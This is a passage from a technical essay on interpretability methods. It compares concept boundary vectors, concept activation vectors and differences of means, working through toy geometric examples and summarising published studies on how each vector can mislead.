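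A wrong label can do more damage. Suppose someone adds a plain photograph at (0, 1) to the striped set by mistake. It is now the nearest "striped" neighbour of all three plain photographs. Both surviving pairs contain it, and the CBV becomes (−0.92, −0.38), which points away from the real striped photographs. The difference of means hardly changes, from (0.95, 0.32) to (0.96, 0.26), because averaging over all examples dilutes an outlier, whereas searching for nearest neighbours across the gap tends to select it. The mistake also means that no line can separate the two sets, so A1 no longer holds and a CAV would have no guarantee either.

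In his digit experiments, Walker used only images that the network classified correctly, which should remove many cases of this kind. He could filter this way because the concepts were the network's own classes. An analyst studying "striped" in a network without such a class would have to check the images another way.

The number of pairs also depends on how far apart the clouds are. When they are far enough apart, every point in one cloud has the same nearest neighbour in the other, the point that sticks out furthest towards the first. So as two clouds of fixed shape move apart, the number of pairs eventually drops to one. In the toy example, moving the striped photographs 10 units to the right is enough. This may explain why Walker found fewer pairs in the later layers of the vision transformer, where classes tend to be better separated.

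Walker acknowledges that a CBV could overfit when there are few pairs, but he considers the decline in the number of pairs "a feature and not a bug", because that number reflects the geometry of the boundary. He also reports that the CBVs remained faithful to the relationships between concepts in further tests. The number of pairs does carry information about the geometry, but the CBV then depends on the fewest activations when the concepts are furthest apart relative to their spread.

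With few pairs, the boundary normal vectors also seem more closely aligned than they are. For N independent random unit vectors, the root mean square of R is 1/√N in any number of dimensions, which gives 0.1 for 100 vectors, 0.5 for four and 1 for one. An average similarity of 0.5 between a CBV and its boundary normal vectors is therefore well above chance if there are 100 of them, but typical of chance if there are only four.

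This affects two results in *Concept Boundary Vectors*. Walker found that the training losses of the concept vectors fell from layer to layer in the vision transformer, and he took this as evidence that the concepts were becoming more linearly separable. But a CBV's loss is 1 − R, which tends to fall when there are fewer pairs even if nothing else changes. He also found that CBVs were more similar to the boundary normal vectors than CAVs were, especially in later layers. He names the smaller number of pairs as a possible reason and, as a baseline, plots the similarity that a CBV reaches when fitted to random unit vectors. But a CBV is defined as the unit vector with the highest average similarity to these boundary normal vectors, so a CAV cannot have a higher one. The comparison would be more informative with boundary normal vectors from images that were not used to compute either vector.

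### Why "normal" is only approximate

If the facing edges of the two clouds were flat, parallel and completely filled with activations, the nearest neighbour of each activation on one edge would be directly opposite it on the other. The segment between them would be perpendicular to both edges, as a true normal should be.

Activations are scattered samples, so an activation on one side of the boundary usually has none directly opposite it on the other. If the nearest one is a distance s to the side and the gap has width g, the segment joining the pair is tilted from the perpendicular by arctan(s/g). The tilt is small only if the samples are dense enough that s is small compared with g. This is harder to achieve in high-dimensional spaces, because offsets in every sideways direction contribute to s. In the 64-dimensional layer of Walker's digit network, a flat boundary has 63 such directions.

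The average can be closer to the perpendicular than the individual boundary normal vectors are, because sideways offsets in unrelated directions partly cancel. They cancel more fully as the number of pairs grows. If one cloud sits to the side of the other, most offsets share a direction and don't cancel. Pairs that share an activation help less than separate pairs, because the position of that activation affects all of them. Both pairs in the toy example contain the striped photograph at (4, 3).

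Curvature is another complication, and denser sampling can't remove it. If the gap bends, the perpendicular direction changes along it, and the CBV is a compromise between directions that really differ. Curvature and sparse sampling both lower R, so a low R could come from either.

### The cost of searching by distance

Finding the nearest neighbours means comparing every target activation with every source activation, so the run time is proportional to the product of the two numbers of activations. Walker measured run times for activations of different dimensions and found that they seemed to grow linearly with the number of dimensions. This is expected, since computing a distance takes one subtraction and one multiplication per dimension.

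MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images of each digit. Using all of them would require computing about 36 million distances for one pair of digits and 1.6 billion for all 45 pairs. Training one of Walker's CAVs takes 100 passes through the data, which for 12,000 images means processing 1.2 million activations. The pair search would compute about 30 distances for every activation processed in training. Work on CAVs commonly uses small image sets, and with 60 images per set the search takes very little computation because there are only 3,600 distances. But in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has 100,352 dimensions, each distance takes about 1,600 times as much arithmetic as in Walker's 64 dimensions.

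Methods based on averages avoid the search. *E-TCAV* (2026), for instance, uses SignalCAV, a vector with the same formula as Pattern-CAV and therefore the same direction as a difference of means. Computing it takes a single sum over the activations, so the computation time grows in proportion to the number of images. The CBV requires more computation, which Walker accepts on the grounds that it represents the relationship between concepts more faithfully.

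*E-TCAV* also favours SignalCAV because it is unaffected by the scale of the features. Scale does affect a CBV, because changing the scale of one dimension can change which activations are nearest neighbours. If all the z2 values in the toy example were ten times larger, the plain photograph nearest to the striped one at (4, 3) would be the one at (0, 3) instead of the one at (2, 1). In a real network, one can often multiply one of a layer's activations by ten and divide the corresponding weights in the next layer by ten without changing any prediction, but the CBV could then be computed from different pairs.

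## When do the two vectors point in different directions?

A CAV and a CBV computed from the same activations can point in exactly the same direction or differ by a large angle. The difference depends partly on where the activations lie and partly on how the analyst trains the classifier. The two-dimensional examples below help to separate these causes, because the reader can work out every vector by hand. The examples are invented, and their results are original calculations, not findings from Walker's experiments.

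### Six points on two slanted lines

Suppose the target activations are (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4), and the source activations are (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4). Each set lies on a line of slope 2, and the source points are the target points moved 2 units to the left.

The average activations are (2, 2) for the target and (0, 2) for the source, so the difference of means is (2, 0), or (1, 0) at unit length.

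The CBV has the same direction. The source point nearest to each target point is the one directly to its left, 2 units away, while every other source point is at least 2.24 units away. Likewise, the target point nearest to each source point is the one directly to its right, so all three pairs are mutual nearest neighbours and the algorithm keeps them. Each boundary normal vector is (1, 0), so their average is also (1, 0).

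The maximum-margin classifier is the hyperplane that separates the two sets while lying as far as possible from the nearest activations. Here it is the line 2·z1 − z2 = 0. The left-hand side is 2 for every target point and −2 for every source point, so all six points are 0.894 units from the line. The line's unit normal is (0.894, −0.447), 26.6 degrees away from the other two vectors. A support vector machine with a weak penalty and ridge regression without a penalty both find this normal.

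In this example, no line perpendicular to the CBV separates the two sets. The CBV points along (1, 0), so any such line is vertical, and the target point (1, 0) lies on the same vertical line as the source point (1, 4). The agreement score R doesn't reflect this. It has its maximum value of 1 because the three boundary normal vectors all point in the same direction.

### More points on the same lines

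Now place six evenly spaced points on each segment instead of three. The target points are (1, 0), (1.4, 0.8), (1.8, 1.6), (2.2, 2.4), (2.6, 3.2) and (3, 4), and the source points are again 2 units to the left. The source point directly to the left of a target point is no longer the nearest one, because the next point up the line is closer. The algorithm finds seven different candidate pairs:

| Target | Source | Distance | Direction | Result |
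|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | (0.894, −0.447) | Kept |
| (1.4, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.6) | 1.79 | (0.894, −0.447) | Kept |
| (1.8, 1.6) | (0.2, 2.4) | 1.79 | (0.894, −0.447) | Kept |
| (2.2, 2.4) | (0.6, 3.2) | 1.79 | (0.894, −0.447) | Kept |
| (2.6, 3.2) | (1, 4) | 1.79 | (0.894, −0.447) | Kept |
| (3, 4) | (1, 4) | 2.00 | (1, 0) | Dropped, because (3, 4) is no source point's nearest neighbour |
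| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2.00 | (1, 0) | Dropped, because (−1, 0) is no target point's nearest neighbour |

The CBV is now (0.894, −0.447), the same as the maximum-margin normal. The difference of means is still (1, 0). (The misprinted version of the algorithm would also keep the pair (3, 4) and (1, 4), which turns the CBV by about 4 degrees to (0.93, −0.38).)

Six points happen to be a lucky number, since the best match for each point is then exactly one step up the line. Other numbers of points give other directions:

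| Points in each set | CBV | Angle from the maximum-margin normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | 26.6° |
| 4 | (0.71, −0.71) | 18.4° |
| 5 | (0.83, −0.55) | 7.1° |
| 6 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0° |
| 7 | (0.93, −0.37) | 4.8° |

With four or five points on each segment, the CBV turns too far, and with seven it doesn't turn far enough. The error is at most arctan(s / 3.58), where s is the spacing between neighbouring points, so it approaches zero as the spacing shrinks. With 101 points on each segment, it is below 1 degree. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in this example, because all the pairs have the same sideways offset.

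### What a CAV approaches with long training

The maximum-margin normal matters for CAVs because logistic regression approaches it, even without a penalty or an explicit margin objective. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linearly separable data, with any starting weights and a sufficiently small step size.

Gradient descent changes the weights w by repeatedly adding

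η · Σ g_i · y_i · z_i,

where η is the step size, z_i is an activation, y_i is 1 for target examples and −1 for source examples, and g_i is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. If w starts at zero, every g_i is ½. With equally many examples in each set, the first step therefore points along the difference of means.

As training continues, w grows and the g_i shrink. They shrink exponentially with distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples come to dominate the sum. In the six-point example, a CAV that starts from zero first points along (1, 0), and its direction eventually approaches (0.894, −0.447). Training time therefore determines whether the CAV is closer to the difference of means or the maximum-margin normal. Penalising long weight vectors has a similar effect to short training. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and others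 that the penalised solution approaches the maximum-margin normal as the penalty goes to zero.

The approach is very slow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points along the maximum-margin normal and, for almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The angle between w and the limit thus shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Halving it late in training means squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in the same way, as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the length of the last layer's weights only doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000, from 13.6 to 27.5.

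It is unclear how close Walker's CAVs came to this limit. He trained for 100 epochs on about 12,000 images in batches of 64, which is roughly 19,000 steps. He used the Adam optimiser for the digit network but doesn't say which optimiser he used for the linear classifiers. If it was also Adam, the theorem doesn't apply, because Adam rescales each weight's updates separately. In one of Soudry and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained with Adam for 2 million epochs separated the data without error but didn't approach the maximum-margin normal.

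Walker's classifier also has no intercept, the constant b in w · z + b, so its hyperplane must pass through the origin. This makes no difference in the six-point example, where the best line passes through the origin anyway. But if all six points move 10 units to the right, the target point (11, 0) and the source point (9, 0) lie in the same direction from the origin, and no line through the origin can separate them. The shift doesn't change the CBV or the difference of means, since both depend only on differences between activations. Soudry and colleagues show that even with an intercept, the limit can differ slightly from the usual maximum-margin normal if gradient descent trains the intercept like any other weight.

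### Both vectors depend on the boundary, but differently

A fully trained CAV, like a CBV, depends only on activations near the boundary. *A Geometric Algorithm for Scalable Multiple Kernel Learning* (2012) explains that finding the maximum margin is equivalent to finding the shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes. The maximum-margin normal points along this segment, so activations deep inside either hull have no effect on it.

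However, each end of the segment can be any weighted average of activations from the same cloud, not just a single activation. In the six-point example, one of the shortest segments joins the source point (0, 2) to (1.6, 1.2), which lies between the target points (1, 0) and (2, 2). The CBV can't use (1.6, 1.2) because no activation is there, so it pairs (0, 2) with (2, 2) instead. This is why the two vectors point in different directions with three points per set and in the same direction once more points fill the lines.

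According to *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines*, a support vector machine with a stronger penalty maximises the margin between "reduced" convex hulls, in which no single activation can have more than a certain share of the weight. If the cap is 1/n for a set of n activations, they must all have the same weight, and the hull shrinks to their average. When both hulls shrink this way, the support vector machine gives the difference of means. In the six-point example, a cap of ⅓ gives (1, 0), and any cap of 0.4 or more gives (0.894, −0.447).

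The share of activations that are support vectors depends on the layer's dimension. Soudry and colleagues show that a classifier without an intercept almost always has at most d support vectors in d dimensions. For Walker's 64-dimensional layer, this would mean at most 64 of roughly 12,000 activations. But when Schmalwasser and colleagues trained support vector machines on 50 concept images and 50 random images in layers with at least 100,000 dimensions, most of the images were support vectors. The share ranged from 52% to 88% for the concept images and from 79% to nearly 100% for the random ones, depending on the network. With so few images in so many dimensions, the activations near the boundary are no longer a small subset but most of the data.

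### When the gap bends

Adding more points doesn't always make the two vectors' directions more similar. Suppose the target activations form tight clusters at (1, 0) and (2, 14), and the source activations form tight clusters at (0, 0) and (−1, 10). If we treat each cluster as a single point, there are two mutual pairs. The lower pair is 1 unit apart in the direction (1, 0), and the upper pair is 5 units apart in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

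| Vector | Direction | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin normal | (1, 0) | 0° |
| CBV | (0.89, 0.45) | 26.6° |
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° |

The maximum-margin normal depends only on the lower pair, because the two hulls are closest there. The CBV gives both pairs equal weight. The difference of means averages the two steps without rescaling them first, so the longer step has five times more influence than the shorter one.

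Adding another target cluster at (2, 34) and another source cluster at (−1, 30) creates a third pair, which also has direction (0.6, 0.8). The maximum-margin normal stays the same, but the CBV turns to (0.81, 0.59), 36 degrees away from the normal.

Both directions are valid, but for different aims. Only the narrowest part of the gap matters for separating the clouds with as much room as possible. Averaging over the pairs, as Walker does, is more reasonable for describing how to get from one concept to the other at a typical place along the gap. But when the directions differ this much, assumption A2 (homogeneity) is in doubt.

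### Why a briefly trained CAV varies

In the six-point example, a line with any normal between 0 and 45 degrees clockwise from (1, 0) can separate the two sets. Without an intercept, the range narrows to 14 to 37 degrees. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy with its normal anywhere in this range. The normal may then turn only slowly, because the updates become small once the classifier is confident on every example.

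The starting weights are another source of variation. Each update adds a weighted sum of activations to w, so gradient descent can't change any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the activations. That part also doesn't affect how the classifier labels the examples, since its dot product with each activation is zero.

In two dimensions, the activations usually span the whole space and leave no residue, but in a large network they span only a small part of it. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones, the activations span at most 120 of the 100,352 dimensions in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. If the starting weights point in a random direction, about 99.9% of their squared length is residue.

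How much this matters depends on the length of the vector that training adds. If the residue has length r and two training runs add the same vector of length L, the cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs is about L² / (L² + r²). This is 0.5 when L equals r, 0.9 when L is three times r and 0.99 when L is ten times r. Soudry and colleagues proved that the effect of the starting weights vanishes as training continues indefinitely, but this happens because L grows without limit, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

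An analyst can avoid the residue by starting w at zero. A penalty on w also works, because it shrinks the residue at every step. Otherwise the residue can affect a TCAV score, since a logit's gradient may point partly along it. The resulting variation in scores is separate from the variation Wenkmann and Garreau studied, which comes from the choice of random images.

Walker's digit network has only 64 dimensions at the layer he used, and he had thousands of images, so their activations probably span most or all of those dimensions. But if he recorded the activations after the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron might be zero for every image of both digits. The classifier's weight for that neuron would then keep its starting value, even with Adam.

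### What the rotation test can show

In Walker's rotation test, the CBV's loss rose more sharply than the classifier's. *Concept Boundary Vectors* reports a larger difference in three dimensions than in two.

This comparison depends on the classifier's length, which the paper doesn't give in its description of the test. In the six-point example, rotating the CBV by 20 degrees raises its loss by 0.06. For a classifier of length 1 that points along the maximum-margin normal and has no intercept, a 20-degree rotation towards (1, 0) raises the average logistic loss by about 0.07, from 0.34 to 0.41. If the classifier is ten times as long, the same rotation raises the loss from 0.0001 to 0.91. The two classifiers have the same direction and boundary, but the longer one appears far more sensitive to rotation than the CBV.

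The classification loss can look flat or steep depending on how long the classifier has trained, so the test doesn't show that a CBV's direction is always more tightly determined than a CAV's.

### Can a CBV keep a residue too?

A CBV has no residue because it is the rescaled average of the boundary normal vectors, but the free-length version can keep a residue of its starting vector. Each step of gradient descent on that version's loss, |1 − v · u|, adds or subtracts a multiple of a boundary normal vector u, so any part of the starting vector perpendicular to all the boundary normal vectors never changes.

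This residue would last longer than a CAV's. A CAV's weights keep growing on separable data, so the residue has less and less effect on its direction. The free-length CBV stops growing once its dot products with the boundary normal vectors are close to 1. For example, if all the boundary normal vectors are the same, the part of the CBV that training determines has length 1. A residue of length 0.5 would then leave the CBV 26.6 degrees away from the normal vectors, however long training continued.

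The residue disappears if the boundary normal vectors span the whole space, which takes at least 64 pairs in the digit network. It is more likely to be a problem in the vision transformer, which has 768 dimensions at each layer and fewer pairs in its later layers. The starting values could have influenced some of Walker's CBVs there if he used the free-length version, but shouldn't have if he kept the vector at unit length.

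### Agreement under neural collapse

All these differences can disappear when a network trains for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described the process, which they call neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks, covering three types of architecture and seven image datasets, well beyond the point where the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. In the last layer before the logits, they observed four trends:

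- The activations of each class shrink towards the class's average.
- The class averages become equally far from the overall average and equally far from each other, like the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four).
- The network's weights for each class line up with that class's average, measured from the overall average.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest average.

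The first trend alone makes the vectors point in the same direction. If the target class has shrunk to a single point m₊ and the source class to m₋, there is only one pair of points, so the CBV has the direction of m₊ − m₋, which is also the difference of means. The segment joining the two points is the shortest between the two hulls, so the maximum-margin normal has this direction too. With the third trend, so does the normal to the network's own class boundary, because it is the difference between the two classes' weights.

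If the CAV has no intercept, the two vectors point in the same direction only if m₊ and m₋ are also equally far from the origin. If m₊ is (2, 0) and m₋ is (0, 1), their difference has direction (0.89, −0.45), but the best boundary through the origin has the normal (0.45, −0.89), about 37 degrees away. The starting weights can also make the directions differ. Two collapsed classes span at most two dimensions, so in a 64-dimensional layer, gradient descent would leave the starting weights unchanged in at least 62 dimensions.

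*Prevalence of Neural Collapse* covers only the last layer and the network's own classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but finds that it does not occur on test images, for example with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two vectors may therefore still point in different directions when they are computed from new images.

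Collapse can make the CBV less stable for a concept that covers several classes. Suppose "striped" covers zebras and tigers, "plain" covers horses and lions, and the four class averages are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every striped class is then equally far from every plain class, so which activations are nearest neighbours depends on tiny remaining differences. If only a zebra–horse pair is selected, the CBV is 45 degrees away from the difference of means, but adding a tiger–lion pair makes them point in the same direction.

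Walker's digit network was probably only partly collapsed. He trained it for 5 epochs, while Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 on MNIST. They also used weight decay, a penalty on the network's weights, which PyTorch's default settings for Adam leave out. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a recent proof that wide networks collapse when trained with weight decay, but the proof wouldn't cover Walker's network. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual and begins before a network reaches zero training error, so Walker's network may already have started to collapse.

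Walker's results also suggest that the collapse was incomplete. If it had been complete, any three class averages would form an equilateral triangle, and two vectors with the same target, such as 0_6 and 0_7, would always have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The similarities between his CBVs with the target 0 clearly varied.

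## What does each vector reveal about a concept, and where can it mislead?

A researcher who computes a concept vector for "striped" may want to know any of three things:

- Can one tell from a layer's activations whether an image shows stripes?
- In which direction do the activations move when someone adds stripes to an image?
- Does the network use stripes to choose a class?

A probe's accuracy on new images measures how well the concept can be read from the network's activations. The difference between the mean activations of two sets of images approximates the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, provided the sets differ, on average, only in that concept. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the concept, because both come from activations alone. Finding that out requires a test on the network's output, such as the sensitivity scores that *α-TCAV* uses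 for this purpose.

The CBV describes how the two clouds of activations differ where they are closest, which doesn't quite answer any of the three questions. For 0_6, it summarises the differences between the 0s and 6s whose activations lie closest together, but a typical 0 may differ from a typical 6 in other ways.

None of the experiments in this section seems to have included CBVs, so the claims about CBVs below are original calculations or untested expectations.

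### How shared noise tilts a classifier

A classifier can put weight on a feature that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose each activation has two numbers:

z1 = t + e and z2 = e.

Here t is 1 for striped photographs and 0 for plain ones, and e is brightness, which varies equally in both sets. Adding stripes moves an activation by (1, 0), and the difference of means recovers this direction. But z1 alone can't reliably separate the two sets, because a bright plain photograph can have the same z1 as a dim striped one. Subtracting z2 from z1 removes the brightness and leaves t. The classifier's normal is therefore (0.71, −0.71), 45 degrees from the direction in which stripes move the activations. The weight on z2 is negative because it cancels brightness, not because stripes lower z2.

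Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such an unrelated signal a distractor. They also derive the tilt for features with independent noise of their own. In slightly different notation,

z1 = t + p·e + n1 and z2 = q·e + n2,

where e has variance 1, n1 and n2 are independent noise with variance σ², and p and q set how strongly e affects each feature. For a weight vector (1, w2), the average of w · z differs by 1 between the two sets, whatever w2 is. The choice of w2 only affects the variance within each set:

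variance = σ²(1 + w2²) + (p + q·w2)².

This is smallest when

w2 = −pq / (σ² + q²).

The weight w2 is zero only if p or q is zero, meaning that e leaves at least one of the two features unaffected. With p = q = 0.71 and σ = 0.5, w2 is −0.67 and the normal is 34 degrees from (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues prove that a lower variance with the same average gap increases the expected likelihood in logistic regression, so the classifier favours the tilted direction.

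The scale of the features can also make the two vectors point in different directions. If stripes raise two independent, equally noisy features, z1 and z2, by 1 each, the classifier's normal and the difference of means both point along (1, 1). Multiplying z1 by ten in every photograph turns the difference of means to (10, 1). Logistic regression without a penalty instead divides the weight on z1 by ten, so the classifier's normal turns to (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same photographs therefore falls from 1 to 0.20.

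### Checking vectors against a known direction

To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in only one concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed one body part of computer-generated birds. For each pair, the activation with the concept minus the activation without it gives the true direction for that image. A vector's alignment score is its average cosine similarity to these directions.

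In VGG16, the difference of means had significantly better alignment than a support vector machine CAV at all 13 convolutional layers, on all three datasets, but the CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The trends were the same in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. Putting the features on a common scale improved the CAVs' alignment, but the difference of means still had better alignment.

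This score has the same form as the CBV's objective. The best vector by this score is the average of the true directions, each scaled to unit length. A CBV is computed with the same formula, but from nearest neighbours instead of matched images. How well it approximates the true direction therefore depends on how closely the nearest activation in the other cloud matches the activation of the same image with the concept changed.

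Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to make networks ignore the timestamp or the added brightness. They continued training with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector, then added the timestamp or brightness to every test image. Accuracy on these images was as follows:

| Network and dataset | No correction | Support vector machine CAV | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, X-rays | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
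| VGG16, skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, X-rays | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, X-rays | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The difference of means did better in five of the six cases, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. For ResNet18 on skin lesions without timestamps, it reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76, while the support vector machine CAV reduced it to 0.82.

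The choice of vector also affects conclusions about what a network uses. In the bird dataset, a single body part defines each of the ten classes, so a network has to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while trained classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, every method gave the largest possible distance. Pahde and colleagues also constructed a two-dimensional network whose output doesn't change along the concept's direction. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the CAV's sensitivity depended on the direction of the noise.

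Their recommendation depends on the task. For deciding whether an image contains a concept, they consider a classifier's normal the better choice.

### Do nearest pairs have the same problem?

The six points on two slanted lines in the previous section are an example of the distractor problem. The concept moves each point 2 units to the right, and position along the line is shared noise. The difference of means recovers the concept's direction, (1, 0), but as more points fill the lines, both the CBV and the maximum-margin normal end up 26.6 degrees away from it. This happens because a search for the closest pairs favours those in which differences in noise cancel part of the concept's shift.

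An approximation shows how this depends on the density of the activations. Instead of selecting the nearest neighbours, give every pair of a target and a source activation the weight exp(−βd²/2), where d is the distance between them. A larger β concentrates the weight on close pairs, much as denser sampling would. If both clouds follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the weighted average of the differences is

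(I + 2βΣ)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋).

For β = 0, this is the difference of means. As β grows, its direction approaches Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), the normal of Fisher's linear discriminant. In the two-feature example with σ = 0.5, the angle from the true direction changes like this:

| β | Angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 22° |
| 5 | 30° |
| Very large | 34° |

Lowering the penalty in ridge regression from very large to zero moves its weight vector through the same directions. A CBV might therefore behave somewhat like a ridge classifier whose penalty depends on how densely the activations fill the space. This comparison is rough because the calculation leaves out Walker's filtering of pairs and the rescaling of each difference to unit length.

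Noise gets much harder to match when it varies in many directions. Covering ten levels of noise in each of k independent directions takes about 10^k activations, or 1,000 for three directions and 10 billion for ten. With roughly 6,000 images of each digit, Walker's search could probably cancel only a few strong sources of shared noise, which would put the CBV between the difference of means and a fully trained CAV.

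### Horses and their pastures

The difference of means is robust only to noise that is balanced between the two sets. If most photographs of horses show a pasture and most other photographs don't, the difference also reflects the pasture.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much probes rely on such correlations. For each concept, they trained a probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples. Although the second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, it averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

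Some similarity is expected because the original probe selected the false positives, so they tend to have the features it gives weight to. A new probe trained on them would partly reproduce the original even if the original's mistakes came from random noise instead of real correlations.

A test with swapped backgrounds gives better evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects in the test images and pasted them onto random scenes that don't contain the concept. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

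| Method | Original images | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Probe trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The probe trained on outlines lost only about 4 points, so the new images still contained usable information about the objects. Most of what the other two methods had learned therefore seems to have come from the surroundings, although pasted objects look unnatural, which could explain part of the drop.

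Even so, the vectors were somewhat related to their concepts. For every method, moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the probability of dog-breed classes about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

Larger training sets, of up to 250 images with the concept and 250 without, improved the accuracy of the classifiers but not of the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since one counterexample among 100 images barely moves the mean.

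A concept boundary vector (CBV) should give counterexamples much more influence than a difference of means does. Suppose z1 is 1 if a photograph shows a horse and 0 if it doesn't, and z2 is the same for a pasture. Nine of ten horse photographs show a horse in a pasture, at (1, 1), and the tenth shows a horse on a beach, at (1, 0). Nine of ten photographs without horses show no pasture either, at (0, 0), and the tenth shows an empty pasture, at (0, 1). The difference of means is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees from the horse direction. The CBV is (1, 0), because every horse in a pasture is nearest to the empty pasture, and the horse on the beach is nearest to the photographs with neither. The maximum-margin normal is also (1, 0). Without the two exceptions, all three vectors would be (0.71, 0.71), because nothing in the data would distinguish horses from pastures.

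Matching photographs by background helps in this example because horses and pastures affect different features. Matching by brightness distorted the earlier "striped" vector because brightness and stripes both affected z1. Both situations could occur in a real layer, so it is unclear whether a CBV would usually be closer to the true direction than a difference of means. Applying the paired-image test of Pahde and colleagues to CBVs would show this directly.

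### How much the vector depends on the sample

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the sum of the variances of all the CAV's entries shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so using four times as many random images halves the typical error. They keep the concept images fixed and assume that the classifier's weights approach a definite limit. They also prove similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means.

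Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and others showing that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are computed from different image datasets.

*α-TCAV* models the instability that remains in TCAV scores when sensitivities are near zero by treating an image's sensitivity S as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. If the concept has no real influence, μ is zero and S is positive half the time, however large N is. The image's yes-or-no value then has a variance of ¼, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. Averaging over five independent runs reduces the variance to 0.05. The smooth score that matches this average uses only one CAV and has a variance of about 0.032, roughly a third less.

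No comparable theorem seems to exist for CBVs, and the 1/N rule may not apply to them. If N activations vary in k directions, the typical distance between neighbouring activations shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/k). For k = 10, doubling the number of activations reduces this distance by 7%, whereas it reduces a CAV's typical error by 29%.

Random photographs are another problem for CBVs because some will contain the concept. If one in 1,000 shows stripes, a set of 50 will usually have none, but a set of 5,000 will have about five. Like the mislabelled photograph in the toy example, these five could determine much of the CBV, though they would barely affect a classifier trained on thousands of photographs. Adding random photographs could therefore make a CBV worse. Walker avoids this by contrasting one digit with another.

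### Following a concept through the network

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three other properties of CAVs: consistency between layers, entanglement with other concepts and dependence on position. It uses ImageNet photographs, images of skin lesions and a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which the true relationships between concepts and classes are known.

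Two vectors for the same concept are consistent if moving an activation along the vector in one layer has the same effect as moving the resulting activation along the vector in a later layer. Let f be the network's computation between the two layers, a an activation in the earlier layer, and v₁ and v₂ the two vectors. One can write the consistency error as

‖f(a + v₁) − (f(a) + v₂)‖,

which is zero when the two movements match. *Explaining Explainability* finds that they typically don't.

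For example, suppose a single neuron is followed by a ReLU, v₁ is 2, and two images have activations −3 and 1. Adding v₁ gives −1 and 3, so after the ReLU the first image's output stays at 0 and the second's rises from 1 to 3. No single v₂ can equal both changes, 0 and 2. The best compromise, v₂ = 1, leaves an error of 1 for each image.

If f(a) = M·a + c, adding v₁ to any activation a moves f(a) by M·v₁, so v₂ = M·v₁ is consistent. Differences of means satisfy this equation if they keep their original length. Classifier normals generally don't, as the example with the rescaled feature showed, and neither do CBVs, because M can change which activations are nearest neighbours.

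TCAV scores from two layers can conflict even when both are calculated correctly, because the CAVs may capture different aspects of the concept, such as the colours of stripes in one layer and their regular spacing in another.

Two concepts are entangled when their vectors overlap, as those for brown hair and black hair do. If the vector for "striped" also points towards "four-legged", a high score for the class "zebra" could come from either concept. Nicolson and colleagues compare the cosine similarities between CAVs to find such associations, and a researcher could do the same with CBVs.

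A vector can depend on position because a flattened convolutional layer has a separate entry for each channel at each position. If the stripes are mostly on the left in the example images, the vector may miss stripes on the right. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid this by adding up each channel over all positions before training, which also raised their classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%. Adding up the positions before or after computing the vector gives the same result for the difference of means. The order can change a CBV, because distances between flattened activations depend on where things are in the images, and these distances affect which pairs the search selects. The digit layer in *Concept Boundary Vectors* comes after a linear embedding and has no grid of positions, so this choice doesn't arise there.

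### Spread and sub-groups

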